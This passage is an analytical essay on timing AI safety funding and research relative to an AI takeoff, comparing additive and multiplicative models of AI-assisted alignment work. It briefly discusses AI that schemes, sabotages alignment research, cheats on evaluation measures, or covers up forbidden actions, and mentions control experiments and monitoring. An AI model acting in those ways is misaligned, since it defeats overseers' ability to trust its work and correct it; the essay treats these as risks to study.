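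A reader objected to leaving out investment returns, because some funds that invest in AI had recently earned so much that he thought it reasonable to expect 50 to 100% a year. Dickens usually assumes 5% above inflation, which would barely change his results. He replied that a few excellent years don't show that the next ones will be as good, since investors can see the same record and prices probably already reflect it. That is a good reply to an argument from past returns, but a weaker one to someone who has a specific reason to think the market underestimates AI. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought argues that investors do underestimate it and that donors could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money.

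In the exact case, this disagreement can matter as much as the one about timelines. The table gives the best yearly share to spend.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 12% | 6% | Wait |
| 25% | 34% | 27% | 14% |

At a return of 100%, the funder should wait in all three cases, but only if she expects such returns to last until transformative AI arrives. Forethought also disputes the assumption that money is worthless after AGI arrives. If funders can still use their savings then, an early arrival is less of a reason to spend now.

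Another recent model, from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), concerns computing power instead of money. An AI company divides its computing power between improving its AI, making it safer and serving customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months, and the company's computing power doubles every six months. At first, 50% goes to improving AI, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The company can take extra computing power for safety from customers, who then get less service, or from work on improving AI, which then takes longer.

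If customers give up about two months' worth of service in total, and the company uses more of the extra computing power early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the total hazard over the takeoff falls by about half. The starting figures are assumptions for the scenario, not forecasts.

Safety work should come early in this model because the danger is spread over the whole takeoff. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the risk in each of the next seventeen months, while in Cook and Corlouer's model research helps only when AGI arrives. Safety should therefore get more computing power relative to customers at the start, though the total used for safety can still rise because the company has eight times as much computing power by the end.

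The result also depends on an assumption that favours early work. In Gan's model, how much safety researchers learn depends on their share of the company's computing power, regardless of the total. They learn as much from a tenth of it at the start as from a tenth at the end, when the total is eight times as large. If the amount also mattered, there would be more reason to wait.

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines when a company should pause development to learn about safety. Delaying the pause helps only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have lost value by the time the company needs it. In the paper's scenario, even tripling research productivity during the takeoff did not change the best time to start the pause.

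None of the funder models above includes research that becomes cheaper because AI does more of it. In 2022 Cook and Corlouer expected this omission to have little effect on their results, but in the exact case it can change the answer completely. If the research that a given budget buys grows at a rate of g a year, the best share becomes

s = (h − g − ηr) / (1 − η).

If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving each year and investments return 8.5%, research productivity growth of 10% a year lowers the best share to spend from 32% to 18%. If the amount of research a given budget buys doubles every three years, the funder should spend nothing yet, even though AGI is more likely than not to arrive within three years. This extreme result holds only if productivity keeps growing at that rate until AGI arrives and the funder can buy AI research labour at every stage.

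## How AI research labour changes the value of work done now

If AI keeps making research cheaper, a funder may do best to spend nothing yet. The falling cost of research is also the basis of the strongest case for holding back human work. Once an AI system can do alignment research as well as the best of the roughly 600 people counted in technical AI safety in 2025, its developer can run thousands of copies at once and may get more research in a few months than people have produced since the field began. Research that people do today would then be a small part of the total, so 10% more of it would hardly matter.

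The alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel examined this argument in a 2025 post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. He suspects that people who expect most of the relevant work to happen in the late period lack ideas for what to do now, but he grants that their reasoning has some logic. He finds a similar assumption among campaigners for a pause in AI development. Most admit that a pause can't last for ever, so its purpose is to give researchers time to solve alignment. Unless they expect a very long pause, they must expect research to go faster later than it does now.

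### Adding and multiplying

The argument for waiting assumes what Gietelink Oldenziel calls an additive model. Solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it and AI does the rest, and only the total matters. With H units of human research and A units of AI labour, the total is

R = H + A.

In his multiplicative model, people become managers of AI researchers, and the main limit is how well they can direct the work and judge the results. What they have learned from their own research then scales what the AI labour yields:

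R = (H / 100) × A.

Dividing by 100 only sets the scale, so that 100 units of human research are just enough to get one unit of research from each unit of AI labour. Suppose people do 100 units of research now and AI supplies 10,000 units of labour later.

| Model | Total with 100 human units | Total with 110 human units | Gain from 10% more human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10,100 | 10,110 | 10 units (0.1%) |
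| Multiplicative | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 units (10%) |

The same ten units of human work are worth a hundred times as much in the multiplicative model. Gietelink Oldenziel himself suggests a factor of ten as an illustration.

The effect of extra research now on the chance of success depends on how hard alignment is. In the earlier example, alignment might take anything from 10 to 100,000 person-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. If a unit is a person-year and AI does no research, going from 100 to 110 units raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. In the multiplicative model, the gain is the same after AI has added its 10,000 units. In the additive model, it falls to about a hundredth of a percentage point. AI labour therefore makes present research less valuable only to the extent that AI can make progress without relying on human understanding.

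Reality probably lies between the two models. Suppose a share m of the AI labour is useful only in proportion to what people understand, and the rest needs no supervision. Ten per cent more human research then adds 10 units directly and 1,000m units indirectly. If m is 1%, the indirect gain equals the direct one, and if m is 10%, it is ten times as large. To dismiss present research, one has to believe either that AI will need almost no human judgement or that the research does little to improve that judgement.

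It is more plausible that present research does little for later judgement. If four fifths of what people learn now is out of date by the late period, the gain in the multiplicative model falls from 1,000 units to 200. The gain also falls if those people have left the field, because a manager's understanding is hard to pass on in a paper. When a reader asked whether current safety research matters more for training researchers than for its findings, Gietelink Oldenziel replied that both seemed significant to him.

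The multiplicative model supports starting now only if people learn slowly. Understanding gained the day before the AI labour arrives would make that labour just as productive as understanding gained five years earlier, and would be more up to date. But a researcher can't acquire five years of judgement in the six months before the AI labour arrives, and hiring ten beginners wouldn't make up for the missing experience.

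Another reader said that language models multiply a person's competence, and that some people's competence is negative. He got value from them only on subjects he almost knew already, because he usually had to reject several convincing wrong answers before he got a right one. If that holds for research, AI labour will take a team with poor judgement further in the wrong direction. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but he thought they were becoming more dangerous in the worst case as well as more useful in the best case.

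### Will supervision be the bottleneck?

Someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem can study that problem herself, so that she can later supervise AI research on it as a professor supervises students. Or she can work on ways to oversee AI systems in general, such as monitoring their reasoning or having them debate each other. One commenter expected work on oversight to help more, even with her own problem, because he doubted that human supervision would limit AI research for long. He thought a lack of expert supervisors would soon hold developers back less than being unable to use their strongest models without too much risk of catastrophe. Better oversight would let developers use stronger models at the same risk, which would benefit everyone's research.

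Gietelink Oldenziel replied that "the same risk" has no clear meaning. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost nothing to 99%, and he sees no scientific way to settle this without the fundamental research that ranks lower under the objection. The commenter answered that a developer only needs to know, after extensive testing, how likely a particular model used in a particular way is to cause a particular disaster. He did not expect experts to disagree so widely about that. He suggested that if even those probabilities are unavailable, a developer can ask whether its safety team is equally worried by two plans.

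The commenter is right that comparing the risks of two plans is easier than putting a number on either. A developer can sensibly choose the plan that worries its safety team less without knowing how risky either one is. But a team may be equally worried by a weak model and a strong one because it can't see what is wrong with the strong one. The comparison is least reliable when a new model differs most from the ones the team knows, which is also when fundamental research would help most.

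Both sides recommend work that people can do now. In the formulas, oversight research raises A, the amount of AI labour that developers can safely use. If it raises A by 10%, the total rises by about 1,000 units in either model. Oversight research is therefore a good investment even under the additive model, whereas the case for people studying a particular problem themselves depends much more on the multiplicative model.

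### How automated alignment research could fail

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that safely automating alignment research is probably necessary, because making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety still depends on a small number of slow humans, those humans will run out of time unless developers hold that development back.

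His intermediate goal is an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could not build an aligned superintelligence alone might still be able to build an alignment MVP and use it to do the remaining work. If he is right, people working now should ask what research they need to reach this goal, which may be much less than they would need to solve the whole problem.

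Carlsmith thinks an AI that could escape human control could probably also do expert alignment research, so he expects the main obstacle to be getting it to do that research safely.

The AI might secretly seek power, which is called scheming, and so might sabotage the research or do worse work than it could. Even without such motives, it might cheat on whatever measure people use to judge its work or tell them what they want to hear. People might also be unable to tell whether its work is good.

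Other failures are more practical. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to train an AI on and few experts to judge the results. Developers may also neglect the dull work of fitting AI systems to the task. Even a working system may come too late, or get too little computing power. Carlsmith considers these practical failures extremely serious and has no clever solution to them.

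Human research eases the shortage of examples, a benefit the additive model leaves out. A paper whose results are obsolete by the late period may still help train an AI to do research, as long as people agree that the paper is good. But Carlsmith points out that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an expert-level AI should meet. Recording why experts accept or reject a piece of research might therefore be as useful for training as producing more research.

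Companies have their own reasons to solve some of these problems. An AI that cheats on coding tests is a nuisance to people trying to make AI more capable, and an AI company that wants to automate biology will need ways to judge fuzzy scientific work. Alignment researchers may be able to use their solutions. Carlsmith warns that AI might transform AI development before anyone automates the other sciences, in which case the solutions could come too late. Errors may also do more harm in alignment, because wrongly judging a model safe could have irreversible consequences, whereas a failed training run wastes money.

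AI may not speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up the development of more capable AI. Researchers can usually tell more clearly whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. But capability testing may get slower, because once models can do most week-long tasks, researchers will need even longer tasks to see any improvement, whereas many safety tests are short. If AI development speeds up first, the 10,000 units of alignment labour will arrive later than assumed in the case for waiting, or after the systems that needed them.

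### When a computer can check the answer

AI has made great progress in mathematics, where its work can be almost effortless to judge because computers can check proofs written in a language such as Lean step by step. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. By autumn 2026, AI systems were also writing machine-checked proofs in research mathematics.

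Mathematicians can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as they make sure that the theorem in the file is the one they care about and that the checking program works. Even a deceptive AI would have great difficulty getting a false proof past the checker. In the mixed model, m is close to zero for checking a proof, though people may still have to guide the search for one.

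Alignment researchers can rarely check their results automatically. The claim that a system will not turn against people when it gets the chance has no agreed formal statement that a computer could check. The most direct test would be to give the system enough power to take over and see what it does, but nobody can run that test safely. A proof that a system meets some formal definition of honesty would help only if the definition captured what people mean by honesty, which a proof checker can't verify.

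Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of judging research. Some work is easy to judge by a number, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tasks. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments, argue about what the results mean and test their interpretations with more experiments. This process has a good record in fields such as biology. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge, because people can only think and argue about it. It includes overall safety strategies, descriptions of threats that don't exist yet, and theories of what it means to be an agent. Disagreements in philosophy and politics, where people also rely on argument, often last for generations.

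He is cautiously optimistic that experiments of the kind researchers already do will be enough to produce an expert-level AI researcher, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. AI could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging research, and people could apply the best methods to conceptual questions. The main risk is that methods that work on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them. For example, a debate between two AIs might lead human judges to the right answer in physics but mislead them about a safety strategy, and they might not find out until they had used it.

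The comparison with mathematics suggests that once researchers have turned a question into a precise statement that a computer can check, they may lose little by leaving the proof to AI. If people need three years to find the right statement and AI needs four days to prove it, they will get the result sooner by working on the statement now than by attempting proofs of the wrong one.

### Has the late period begun?

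The late period, which begins when AI can do much of the research, seems close or already under way in AI development. Lifland and colleagues based their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

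OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also work on alignment.

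Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, far below the hundredfold ratio in the example. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human workday and the two simply added together, people would still be doing about a quarter of the work, and 10% more human effort would raise the total by 2.4%, compared with 0.1% in the example. The figure covers all of OpenAI's research, so the ratio in alignment could be higher or lower.

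METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 on METR's mostly software tasks. It doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

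The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If so, the true horizon behind a measured 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

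Results on real work are less impressive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to estimate that agents complete 80% of tasks lasting about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas an extrapolation of METR's results gives 26.7 hours for September.

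These results are compatible, because an agent can finish nearly half of all three-hour tasks and still fail too many fifteen-minute ones to be reliable. A 50% success rate is very useful if people can spot failures cheaply, since they can run the agent again. If spotting a failure takes an expert as long as doing the work, as it may in conceptual research, the 80% figure is a better guide. Naam's critics also suggested that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies he studied, and that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone.

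None of these figures measures alignment research directly. Two other METR tests, described by Newsroom America, come closer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, a common job in safety research. METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at the task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring such arguments resembles judging conceptual alignment research, the kind Carlsmith worries about most.

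The gap might not last long. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours for software and 40 to 100 times shorter for alignment research, or about 16 to 40 minutes. If it doubles every four months, AI would reach 27 hours in alignment research in about 21 to 27 months. Nobody has shown that the same growth rate applies to work that is hard to judge, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

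The late period seems to have begun for research tasks that people can specify precisely and check with little effort, but not for choosing what to study or judging a safety argument. Someone who waits for AI to take over all alignment research at once may miss the chance to use it on tasks it can already do.

### Which work can wait

A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post named three kinds of problem that deserve attention before the late period. Researchers have to solve the first kind before they can safely use AI for research. The second kind, such as policy and very conceptual questions, will remain slow to solve even with AI's help. The third kind are problems that AI can barely speed up as they stand, but could solve quickly if people first spent a few years working on them.

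The work needed before people can trust research done by AI has the firmest deadline. It includes oversight, and "control" experiments that test whether safeguards would stop a model trying to cause harm. If this work is late, people may have plenty of AI labour they cannot use. It is also the work where researchers can learn most from current models, so they have little reason to postpone it, even though they will have to repeat much of it on each new generation of models.

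Part of the preparation is automating pipelines, or having AI carry out procedures that people have designed. Developers already use models to write large sets of test questions for other models, and AI could also do much of the work of finding a model's weaknesses by attacking it, or of improving its monitors. Automating research itself would also require AI to choose the questions and interpret the results, which current systems are much less ready to do. A well-built pipeline improves as soon as a better model becomes available, so each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer.

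Preparing beforehand can avoid a long delay. Suppose the late period lasts a year, the 10,000 units of AI labour arrive evenly, and researchers need four months to build pipelines and agree on how to judge the output. If they start only when the period begins, they lose a third of the labour, or about 3,300 units. Ten extra units of human work beforehand would be well worth doing if they prevented this loss, even in the additive model. The loss is smaller if most of the labour comes towards the end. AI is also making software quicker to build, so a pipeline that takes four months today may take weeks by then. It therefore makes more sense to build one some months ahead than many years ahead.

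Work that AI won't speed up much has no such deadline, but it takes the longest. AI can draft a treaty in minutes, but governments still have to negotiate it, and someone still has to persuade developers to accept a costly precaution. Conceptual research may also speed up little, because even if AI produces good arguments quickly, people may still need years to agree on which ones are right. But it doesn't have to wait for physical experiments, so it could speed up a great deal if people found a reliable way to judge it.

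A small amount of early work achieves the most when it turns slow problems into quick ones. In interpretability, for instance, people may have to decide what counts as a good explanation of a neural network's behaviour. Once they have a precise test, AI can search millions of candidate explanations. The commenter's example is the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Such research is risky, because the definition may be wrong or AI may find a better one unaided. It also looks unproductive until it succeeds, so funders who judge projects by yearly results are likely to give it too little money.

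Much of the remaining work can wait. A large set of routine experiments is a good candidate to postpone if AI could soon run them in a week and nobody needs the results to safely use early AI systems that do research. People can write well-specified proposals for these experiments now and hand them to AI later. This works better for experiments that can run in parallel than for a series in which each depends on the one before.

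Stopping all such experiments would still be a mistake. Conceptual researchers need some results to think about, and people who have done a task by hand are better at automating it and noticing when AI does it badly. But these purposes require only a few well-chosen experiments, many fewer than if the results themselves were the aim.

Forecasts of what AI will automate are also unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while METR's estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.7. If specialists can misjudge a single year by that much, a research group shouldn't abandon a type of work because it expects AI to take it over within two years. It can move some staff towards work that AI is unlikely to speed up, and move more as it sees which tasks AI does well.

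## How takeoff speed moves the best schedule

Research left for the late period has to be finished within it, so a funder who plans to buy most of her research from AI systems needs to know whether that period will last two years or one month. A shorter period usually means she should spend more beforehand. But if a fast takeoff also makes alignment research much more productive, she may do better to wait.

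### A small model

A simple model with invented inputs illustrates the effect. A funder has a fixed sum to divide between N early years and a late period of T years. She spends x a year early and z a year late. Each early year produces x^η units of research, and the same rate of spending produces k times as much in the late period. The total is

R = N·x^η + k·T·z^η.

On the best plan, the last dollar does equal good in both periods, so

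x^(η−1) = k·z^(η−1).

Late spending should therefore run at k^(1/(1−η)) times the early rate. Multiplying each rate by the length of its period gives the ratio of early to late spending:

early ÷ late = (N/T) × k^(−1/(1−η)).

If T halves and nothing else changes, this ratio doubles. The factor k covers everything that makes money more effective when it is spent later, including AI labour, better information, interest on savings and the obsolescence of early research.

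Suppose N is 5, η is 0.3 (Cook's guess for research spending) and k is 10. This k matches the guesses by Ord and Christiano that early research may be worth a tenth as much as late research. The funder should then spend 27 times as fast in the late period as before it, however long the late period lasts. With $100 million, her best plans are as follows.

| Late period | Share spent early | Early spending per year | Late spending per month |
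|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.5% | $1.7 million | $3.8 million |
| 1 year | 16% | $3.1 million | $7.0 million |
| 6 months | 27% | $5.4 million | $12.1 million |
| 1 month | 69% | $13.8 million | $30.9 million |

If the late period lasts only a month, a funder who has saved $91.5 million for it has only that month to spend it. Most of the money would go to projects she would reject if she had two years to choose. She does better to spend more of it in the five years before, even though, at the same rate of spending, an early dollar buys less research than a late one.

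The best schedule depends as much on the guess about k as on the length of takeoff. With k at 3, the best early share is 34% for a two-year late period and 93% for a one-month period. With k at 100, it is below 1% for two years and 8% for one month. Two funders who agree about takeoff speed can therefore want very different schedules if they disagree about how useful AI labour will be.

A funder who doesn't know how long the late period will be can't simply plan for its average length. Suppose two years and one month are equally likely. To maximise the expected amount of research, she should spend 18% of her money early. The two-year case counts for more in that calculation because the same money produces over four times as much research as in the one-month case. But if each doubling of total research adds equally to the chance of success, as in Cotton-Barratt's example, extra research is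 most valuable when there is little of it, and the best early share rises to 37%.

The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which sets out the best case for a view of Altman's, argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, and that it is worth giving up some time now to get more later. In the model, with the inputs above, a year of the late period is worth 27 early years. Someone with five early years and a six-month late period would break even if they lost one early year and the late period grew by two weeks.

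That trade is possible only if an earlier start brings a slower takeoff, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the simulations behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), short timelines and fast takeoff tended to go together, partly because the same assumptions make AI speed up research more at every stage. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was correct. He partly expected a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then.

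### When a faster takeoff favours waiting

If the funder spends a sum L in the late period, it produces

k·T^(1−η)·L^η

units of research. The length of the period therefore matters only through k·T^(1−η), which measures how much research a given late budget can buy. If a faster takeoff halves T but raises k by 2^(1−η), that amount stays the same, and so does the best schedule. With η at 0.3, k has to rise by a factor of about 1.6 for each halving. The table shows the best early share if k is 10 for a two-year late period and then changes in different ways.

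| Late period | k stays at 10 | k rises 1.6 times per halving | k doubles per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 6 months | 27% | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 month | 69% | 8.5% | 2.3% |

Which column is closest to the truth depends on why takeoff is fast. If AI needs only a few more improvements to far exceed human ability, T is short, but there is no particular reason to expect AI labour to be more productive, so the funder should spend more early. Takeoff may also be fast because AI labour has become extremely good at research. If alignment researchers can use that labour equally well, their work speeds up too, and k rises as T falls.

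Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster AI has to make researchers' work to double the pace of AI progress, which is the speedup METR found at Anthropic. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers have to find better methods two to three times as fast. But they also need computing power for experiments, so discovery speeds up by less than their work does. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner. Cotra therefore guessed that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that staff had informally reported.

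On this reasoning, if AI labour doubles the speed of both takeoff and alignment research, k doubles. That is more than the factor of 1.6 needed to cancel the shift, so a faster takeoff becomes a reason to spend slightly less early. A faster takeoff favours early spending only if alignment research speeds up by less than about 60% each time the pace of AI progress doubles.

Alignment research could easily fall behind. Carlsmith gave several reasons to expect this, including the difficulty of judging such research, and people still have to direct and check much of it. The tenfold figure is also in dispute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that if AI gave even a sevenfold gain, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar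 question, they typically answered that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, those answers imply that AI speeds up their work only 1.3 times.

This is a good reason to distrust the informal reports, but 1.3 is probably too low. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers measure only what newer models add to it. Both figures also describe AI research in general, so someone choosing a schedule for alignment would learn more by asking alignment researchers the same question with each new generation of models.

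Some necessary work, such as human decision-making, hardly speeds up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagines the technological progress of the last century packed into ten years while people think and decide at their usual speed. The atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project started, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day instead of thirteen. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that a much shorter deadline would probably have led to riskier decisions. MacAskill expects companies to hand decisions to AI sooner than governments do, because governments worry more about data privacy and have slower rules for buying technology. He thinks people can leave many problems, but not all, to a superintelligence they can trust.

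For work that AI doesn't speed up, k is about 1, and the best plan spends at the same rate throughout. The share spent early is then 71% for a two-year late period, 91% for six months and 98% for one month. A funder who pays for both treaty negotiations and machine learning experiments therefore needs two schedules. With a two-year late period, she should spend most of the treaty money early and save most of the experiment money for the late period.

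### Delays that a short late period can't absorb

In the small model, the funder can turn money into research as soon as the late period begins. In practice, she first has to find projects, sign contracts and get access to computing power. If this takes two months, a two-year late period gives her 22 months of research, a six-month period gives her four, and a one-month period gives her none. With k at 10, the best early shares become 9%, 36% and 100%. The delay therefore barely changes the best share in a slow takeoff but can determine it in a fast one. The effect is stronger for hiring people, which takes longer than buying AI labour. She can reduce the delay by choosing projects and agreeing terms beforehand, which is one of the cheaper ways to prepare for a fast takeoff. Similarly, the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model can spend only part of her money during the warning period before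 AGI arrives.

Serial depth also favours starting earlier when takeoff may be fast. If a round of training and testing a model takes three weeks, researchers can fit 34 rounds into two years, eight into six months and one into a single month, however much AI labour they have. A project that needs ten rounds can wait for a two-year late period, but if that period may last only six months, researchers should complete at least two of the rounds before it starts.

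A very fast takeoff may also shorten the rounds, since AI could find ways to learn more from smaller experiments. But developers face the same limit when they train more capable systems. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time it takes to train a new system with each set of improvements, and very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model. Long training runs therefore leave fewer rounds in a given period but also tend to make the period longer. A fast takeoff is most likely to leave too little time for rounds that depend on people, such as reviewing a safety argument or agreeing on what a result means.

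### Problems that early work can't solve

More research isn't always useful, because a partial solution to some problems is worth nothing. One unit is the amount of research the whole fund would buy in a single early year. In the small model, with k at 10, the best plan produces 17.3 units if the late period lasts two years, 7.7 if it lasts six months and 4.0 if it lasts one month. Spending everything early produces 3.1 units.

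If making AI safe takes ten units, no schedule succeeds unless the takeoff is long. The funder should plan for a two-year takeoff even if she gives it only a 20% chance, because her money makes no difference otherwise. If the problem takes three and a half units, she should spend 27% early, which would produce enough in both cases: 3.7 units in a one-month takeoff and 16.9 in a two-year one. The plan for a two-year takeoff spends only 8.5% early and would fail in a one-month takeoff, where it would produce 3.2 units.

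So a funder who thinks alignment is extremely hard may have good reason to bet on a slow takeoff, just as Cotton-Barratt's planner may have good reason to bet on AI arriving late. But she should still keep track of how likely a slow takeoff is. If funders like her start to believe takeoff will be slow because that is the only case they can do anything about, they will undervalue attempts to slow it down.

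Slowing AI progress to leave time for alignment may be hard. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland says he and his co-writers had difficulty with its hopeful ending. In that ending, an American company notices signs that its AI is sabotaging alignment research, slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months before China catches up, which turns out to be enough, though nobody at the company can be confident that it was. The writers also tried to imagine a good ending in which alignment takes more than two or three months of slower progress, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic to them.

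This is some evidence of how hard a long slowdown looked to a small group of forecasters writing about a race with a rival close behind, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible. A funder who needs ten units of research could reasonably spend some of her early money on making a longer late period possible, for example by developing ways to verify an agreement between the United States and China. If that work raised the chance of a two-year late period from 20% to 25%, it would raise her chance of success by up to five percentage points, while more early research on a problem of that size would add nothing in a fast takeoff.

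### Who does the work

Takeoff speed also affects how much alignment research other people will do. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that this should change what specialists work on. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, so people who worry about catastrophe will do most of the research. They can treat alignment as an ordinary technical problem and try to solve it.

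In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear in systems that are useful but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. Companies want those systems to work, so their researchers, who will greatly outnumber the alignment specialists, will work on the problems too. Shlegeris compared the specialists' position to a collaboration across time with people who may be too careless or may fail to plan ahead. To choose a project, the specialists then have to predict which problems those people will miss and when the others will become obvious to them.

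He had changed his mind about some well-known research proposals for this reason. He now thought developers would probably use their current AI systems to help check new ones, or have AI systems argue against each other, even if no one had written a paper about it. He came to see the early papers on these methods more as forecasts of how far developers could get with them than as proposals.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, accepted the distinction between fast and slow takeoff but doubted that a slow takeoff would make the danger more obvious. Developers train systems to look good, which can hide problems instead of removing them. His main example was learning from human feedback, where people reward the answers that seem best to them. The systems that looked most successful at any time would then be those whose training favoured hidden problems over visible ones.

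Shlegeris answered that people would notice. He thought most machine learning researchers agreed that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way its users disliked, and that they had learned this largely from using it. He expected widespread use of AI to reveal its faults in the same way, and small AI disasters to make the danger even clearer. He added that many people had become more worried about AI over the previous five years just from seeing what it could do.

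Wentworth replied that the example supported him. Facebook's users disliked its pursuit of clicks, so the company had a reason to change. A company has no such reason to fix a problem that nobody notices or traces to its product, so the faults that remain in the long run are the ones people can't see. Fixing the visible problems may even create subtler ones.

Other readers objected to different parts of the argument. One gave the example of engineers correcting a self-driving car with a thousand separate patches until it behaves well most of the time, and argued that an industry full of such work would contribute almost nothing to the safety of a superintelligence. Another said that people with no particular concern about extinction were already doing most alignment research. Whether that is true depends on whether work on today's systems counts as alignment research when nobody knows if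 it will still work on much more capable ones.

Commercial reasons for safety work have grown stronger since the Hugging Face attack, which supports Shlegeris on visible problems. Wentworth's concern is harder to test, because a fully hidden problem leaves no record. Claude models have tried to cover up forbidden actions, but the only known cases are the ones Anthropic's investigators noticed. Applying new detection methods to older models that developers had judged safe would give better evidence. If the new methods rarely found anything serious, ordinary testing would look adequate. If they often did, that would support Wentworth and show which kinds of problem developers tend to miss.

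Research by industry also changes the best schedule. Suppose industry spends money on the same problem as the funder during a two-year late period, and that its money and hers face the same diminishing returns. If industry spends as much as her whole fund, her best early share doubles from 8.5% to 17%. If it spends ten times as much as her fund, her best early share rises to 94%, because her money adds little to such a large late total. Large late spending by industry can therefore favour early spending as much as a very fast takeoff does.

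This applies only to problems that industry will work on, and the funder shouldn't spend money at any date on those that industry will solve anyway. Her original schedule still holds for problems that industry will miss, because the late period stays uncrowded. On Shlegeris's view, a funder who expects a slow takeoff should look for those missed problems now and save much of the money for solving them. Wentworth's reply suggests that she should also search for hidden faults before they become obvious.

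### How long the late period might last

Estimates of takeoff length are hard to compare because people start the clock at different points. Cotra (2026) notes in a footnote to *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder kind of AGI than others do. This makes their takeoff look longer, since the milder system has further to go. A funder needs to know the time between when AI can do much of the alignment research and when people can no longer act on the results. That period may end before superintelligence if people lose control of their AI systems first.

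Much of the recent work concerns software-driven takeoff, in which AI improves itself mainly by finding better methods. The speed depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take less than ten months. If each later one takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take about six and a half years.

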